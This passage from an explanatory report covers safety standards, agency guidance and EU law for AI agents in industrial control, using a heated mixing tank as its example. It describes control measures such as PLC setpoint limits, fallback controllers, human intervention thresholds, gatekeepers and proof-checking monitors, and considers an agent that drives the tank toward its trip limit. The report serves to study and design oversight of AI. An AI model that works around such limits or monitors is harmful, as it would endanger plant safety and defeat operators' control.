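| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | An agent's setpoints change how often the SIS has to act |
| D | Kept from affecting the safety function | A model reads exported temperatures |

At level D, existing safety standards are enough whatever the class of AI. At levels A1 to C, there are no suitable methods for class III AI. The report puts deep-learning models in class II or III, and a general-purpose language model probably belongs in class III, since nobody can specify its correct response to every input. Under this scheme, engineers have no accepted way to put one inside the SIS. The report also limits AI that keeps learning during operation to level D.

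The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. An agent that can push the tank towards its trip limit fits that example, even if a firewall prevents it from sending messages to the SIS. To argue for level D, the plant would have to control the agent's behaviour as well as its connections, for instance with limits in the PLC that stop the heater well before the trip.

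The SIL alone may not show the difference. If the tank's SIS develops a hidden fault once in 500 years and engineers test it annually, its fault rate is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the hardware meets SIL 2 on either scale. But the tank will overheat 20 times as often if the agent drives it to the trip limit every day instead of once in ten years.

Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an uncertified control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. They therefore cannot claim credit for an uncertified AI controller's record beyond that point. For an AI agent, a cautious team would assume many more demands on the safety instrumented system (SIS), and could then design the protection without estimating how the model behaves. This makes the conventional safety function easier to justify than the AI controller.

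#### Ladkin's objection

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that TR 5469 describes the wrong kind of system. TR 5469 divides AI into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. It treats the algorithm much like an ordinary software library, which engineers can check with existing methods.

Ladkin compares this with a modified F-15 on which NASA tested a neural network that helped fly the aircraft after damage. That network was part of the controller and directly influenced the commands to the control surfaces, so a mistake by the network could cause harm without a fault in any separate algorithm. Ladkin concludes that the report doesn't deal adequately with adaptive controllers. Part of the argument depends on the algorithm's output being a prediction, but Ladkin acknowledges that this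 is only the report's example.

Ladkin's paper excludes language models, but they fit the report's division between model and algorithm better than the aircraft does. The weights are the model, and the code that runs them and picks each token is an algorithm that engineers can check. But checking that code gives them almost no evidence about whether the tank gets the right setpoint.

Ladkin's closing suggestion, which matters more for the tank, is that if a system consults a model, engineers need to know which queries it will make and argue that the model is accurate on those. They could do this for queries that fill two numbers into a fixed template, but not for an agent that reads maintenance notes, whose queries they can't predict.

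#### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into requirements in TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI, and AI used to design or verify safety functions. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples, and its committee draft was open for comment until 11 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 is published before TS 22440 is final, its rule for class II will refer to an unfinished specification.

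### The guidance from nine agencies

Regulators and security agencies have moved faster than the standards bodies, but with less detail. The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology came from CISA and ASD's ACSC together with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It has four principles:

- **Understand AI.** Staff should learn how it fails, and keep the skills to run the plant without it.
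- **Consider whether the plant needs it.** Owners should first check whether an established technology would do the job, and find out from vendors what AI their products contain and whether they can switch it off.
- **Establish governance and assurance.** Owners should assign responsibility, test on separate equipment before moving to the live plant, and keep validating the system afterwards.
- **Embed oversight and failsafes.** People should be able to intervene, and the plant should have a way to continue when the AI fails.

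The agencies' firmest judgement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments. They define safety as functional safety, so the judgement plainly covers a model that decides when the SIS trips. It is less clear whether it covers a model that chooses a setpoint between 55 and 65 °C with the interlocks and the SIS in place. A wrong setpoint in that range would spoil a batch without endangering anyone, so it is reasonable to read the guidance as permitting this use.

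The agencies advise owners to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend requiring a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading. The plant can handle advice from a more passive system through its existing procedure for approving changes.

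The fallback has to be conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI, and add the AI's possible failures to their safety procedures and incident plans. On the tank, the PLC might return to a fixed setpoint of 60 °C if the agent misses two replies or the thermometers disagree. The agencies also prefer designs that push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into the plant.

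The guidance leaves the owner to set the maximum error rate, the minimum length of testing and the fallback thresholds. One plant could therefore test for a week and another for a year, and both would be following the guidance. Its worked example is a predictive maintenance system for a generator, with targets such as 25% less downtime. It has no comparable example for AI that controls equipment.

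This is partly because the guidance is broad, and a threshold that suits a tank of warm water could be dangerous for a reactor. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office IT, that AI may not meet the safety standards industrial plants require, and that nobody knows whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. The guidance is voluntary, so an inspector can't cite it as a legal duty.

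### What European law requires

The EU imposes legal duties but changed their timing in 2026. It published the amending regulation on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body for workplace safety standards. The table shows the dates now relevant to a plant.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive |
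| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and security. Stand-alone high-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that decides when to shut down a waterworks pump could qualify, but one that only schedules deliveries would not. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems will qualify.

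If the mixing tank has a powered stirrer, it is more likely to count as machinery, which the amendment moved to a part of the AI Act where only certain provisions apply directly. The Commission must instead write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a further legal act, due by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body for occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should then in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two. In *Digital Omnibus AI*, SRD Rechtsanwälte likewise expects the AI and product-safety rules to be mainly in machinery law.

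Machine makers will still face AI rules in the meantime. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether a model that stays frozen after training counts as self-evolving. If a machine operates with some autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

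That rule suits a general-purpose model rather well because it limits what the machine can do without requiring anyone to predict what the model will do. A manufacturer could meet it on the tank with fixed limits on setpoints and a list of permitted commands. The rule doesn't specify how reliable those limits must be, so manufacturers will probably still look to the functional safety standards for that.

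### Guarantees based on a plant model

Some researchers think that testing and good practice will never be enough for powerful AI, and that its developers should have to prove a numerical limit on the risk. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components, shown here for the tank:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. The tank's version would give the rate of heating, the heat stored in the element and the flow through the valve, with a range for each uncertain value.
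2. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, for example that the temperature never exceeds 90 °C and the level never exceeds 95%.
3. A verifier produces a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated figure.

The proof can cover one proposed plan, or a gatekeeper that lets only proven plans through, rather than every reply a language model could give. Another AI can search for the proof without having to be trusted, because a short conventional program can check what it finds. The Black-Box Simplex monitor is a small example of this idea. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach for uses such as energy and transport.

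Unlike testing, such a proof deals directly with systematic faults and covers inputs that nobody tried. With a proof, establishing a bound of one in a million would not take 340 years.

The most serious objection is that the guarantee applies to the world model, and the real plant may differ from it. If the proof limits the probability of a violation to ε when the model is right, then

P(violation) ≤ ε + P(the world model is wrong)

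Suppose ε is one in a million and the engineers are 99% sure of their model of the tank. The overall bound is then just over 1%, and a better proof can't bring it below 1%. To claim one in a million overall, they would need almost complete confidence in the model. Evidence for that has to come from measuring the real tank, so the limits of testing apply again. Model errors can matter a lot. In Rafy's simulated power network, the filter released many unsafe commands when it overestimated the line limits.

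Supporters can reply that fixed code can check for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a fallback controller if, for example, the tank warms by 3 °C a minute when the model allows at most 2 °C. This works when the difference shows up early enough and the fallback doesn't depend on the same mistake. The physics of a heated tank is simple and well understood, so 99% is probably too pessimistic for it. A reactor with side reactions, or a whole city's water network, would be much harder to model.

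A proof, like a monitor, protects only against harms that the specification covers. Engineers can list the known hazards of one tank, but nobody knows how to specify everything that counts as harm for an AI that acts outside a single plant.

When a plant has an accurate model and a complete specification, conventional software could often plan the actions. A general-purpose AI would be more useful for updating the plant model from technicians' notes, but someone has to check each update before any proof can rely on it.
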